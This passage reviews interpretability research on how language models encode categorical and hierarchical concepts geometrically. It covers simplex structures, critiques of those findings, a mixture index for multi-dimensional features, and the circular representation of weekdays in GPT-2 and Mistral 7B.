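Before most of this work on latents, researchers looked for categories in the geometry of a model's representations. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) represented each value of a category as a vector and studied the shape with those vectors as its corners. K values form a simplex, the simplest solid with K corners, so "mammal", "bird", "reptile" and "fish" form a tetrahedron. They also found that the vectors linking levels of a hierarchy, such as "animal" to "mammal", are perpendicular in a specific sense. They tested this on 957 concepts in Gemma and extended the tests to Llama 3 in the 2025 version.

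Park and colleagues prove that the values form a simplex if the model's internal states can match any probability distribution over those values. Such a model can represent "60% French, 40% Spanish" as easily as pure French, so a simplex doesn't show that the model settles on one value and excludes the others.

A simplex is also hard to avoid, because any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and random points in thousands of dimensions almost never do. Two online replies raised similar objections. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reported that the perpendicular vectors appear even where there should be no hierarchy. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* extended the point to the polytopes (the general name for such shapes) and added theoretical arguments.

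Later work suggests how the geometry could arise. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews findings that networks trained to classify place their classes at the corners of a simplex, and that training on next-token prediction produces a similar structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchical part of the geometry to word co-occurrence. Neither explanation requires the values to compete inside the model.

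*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into simpler features that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or that never occur together. The second kind is a mixture, such as a one-hot code for dog breeds.

Real data seldom fit these definitions exactly, so they measure how close a feature comes to being a mixture. Their index is the largest share of a feature's points that lie close to a single flat slice through its space:

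M = max over v and c of P( |v · f + c| < ε × typical size of v · f + c )

Here f is the feature's position on a token, v and c define the slice, ε is a small number such as 0.1, and the typical size is the root mean square. For seven equally common values at the corners of a simplex, a slice can pass through six corners, so M is 6/7, or 0.86. For seven points evenly spaced around a circle, the slice is a line and passes through at most two of them, so M is 2/7, or 0.29.

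Engels and colleagues ran the test on two-dimensional projections. Seven corners of a simplex can look like a ring when projected onto a plane, so a low score there does not rule out a one-hot code. The test also cannot distinguish competing values from independent features that don't occur together in the data, because both are mixtures. It is useful for detecting a third possibility, in which the autoencoder has split a single continuous feature into mutually exclusive latents.

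Days of the week seem to be such a case. Engels and colleagues found the circle of days in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping latents with similar decoder directions. They report that on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, moving the model's activation along the circle changed its answer predictably. In a later revision, they clarified that such a feature is still linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional subspace, but that one direction is not enough to describe it.

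Latents for Monday and Tuesday could exclude each other because the model represents the day as a single position on a circle. To test this, one can move the activation gradually from one day's position to the next. A one-of-K variable should switch abruptly at some point, while a continuous feature should pass through positions in between that the model can still use. The evidence from Mistral 7B favours a continuous feature, since its circle reflects a continuous notion of time.
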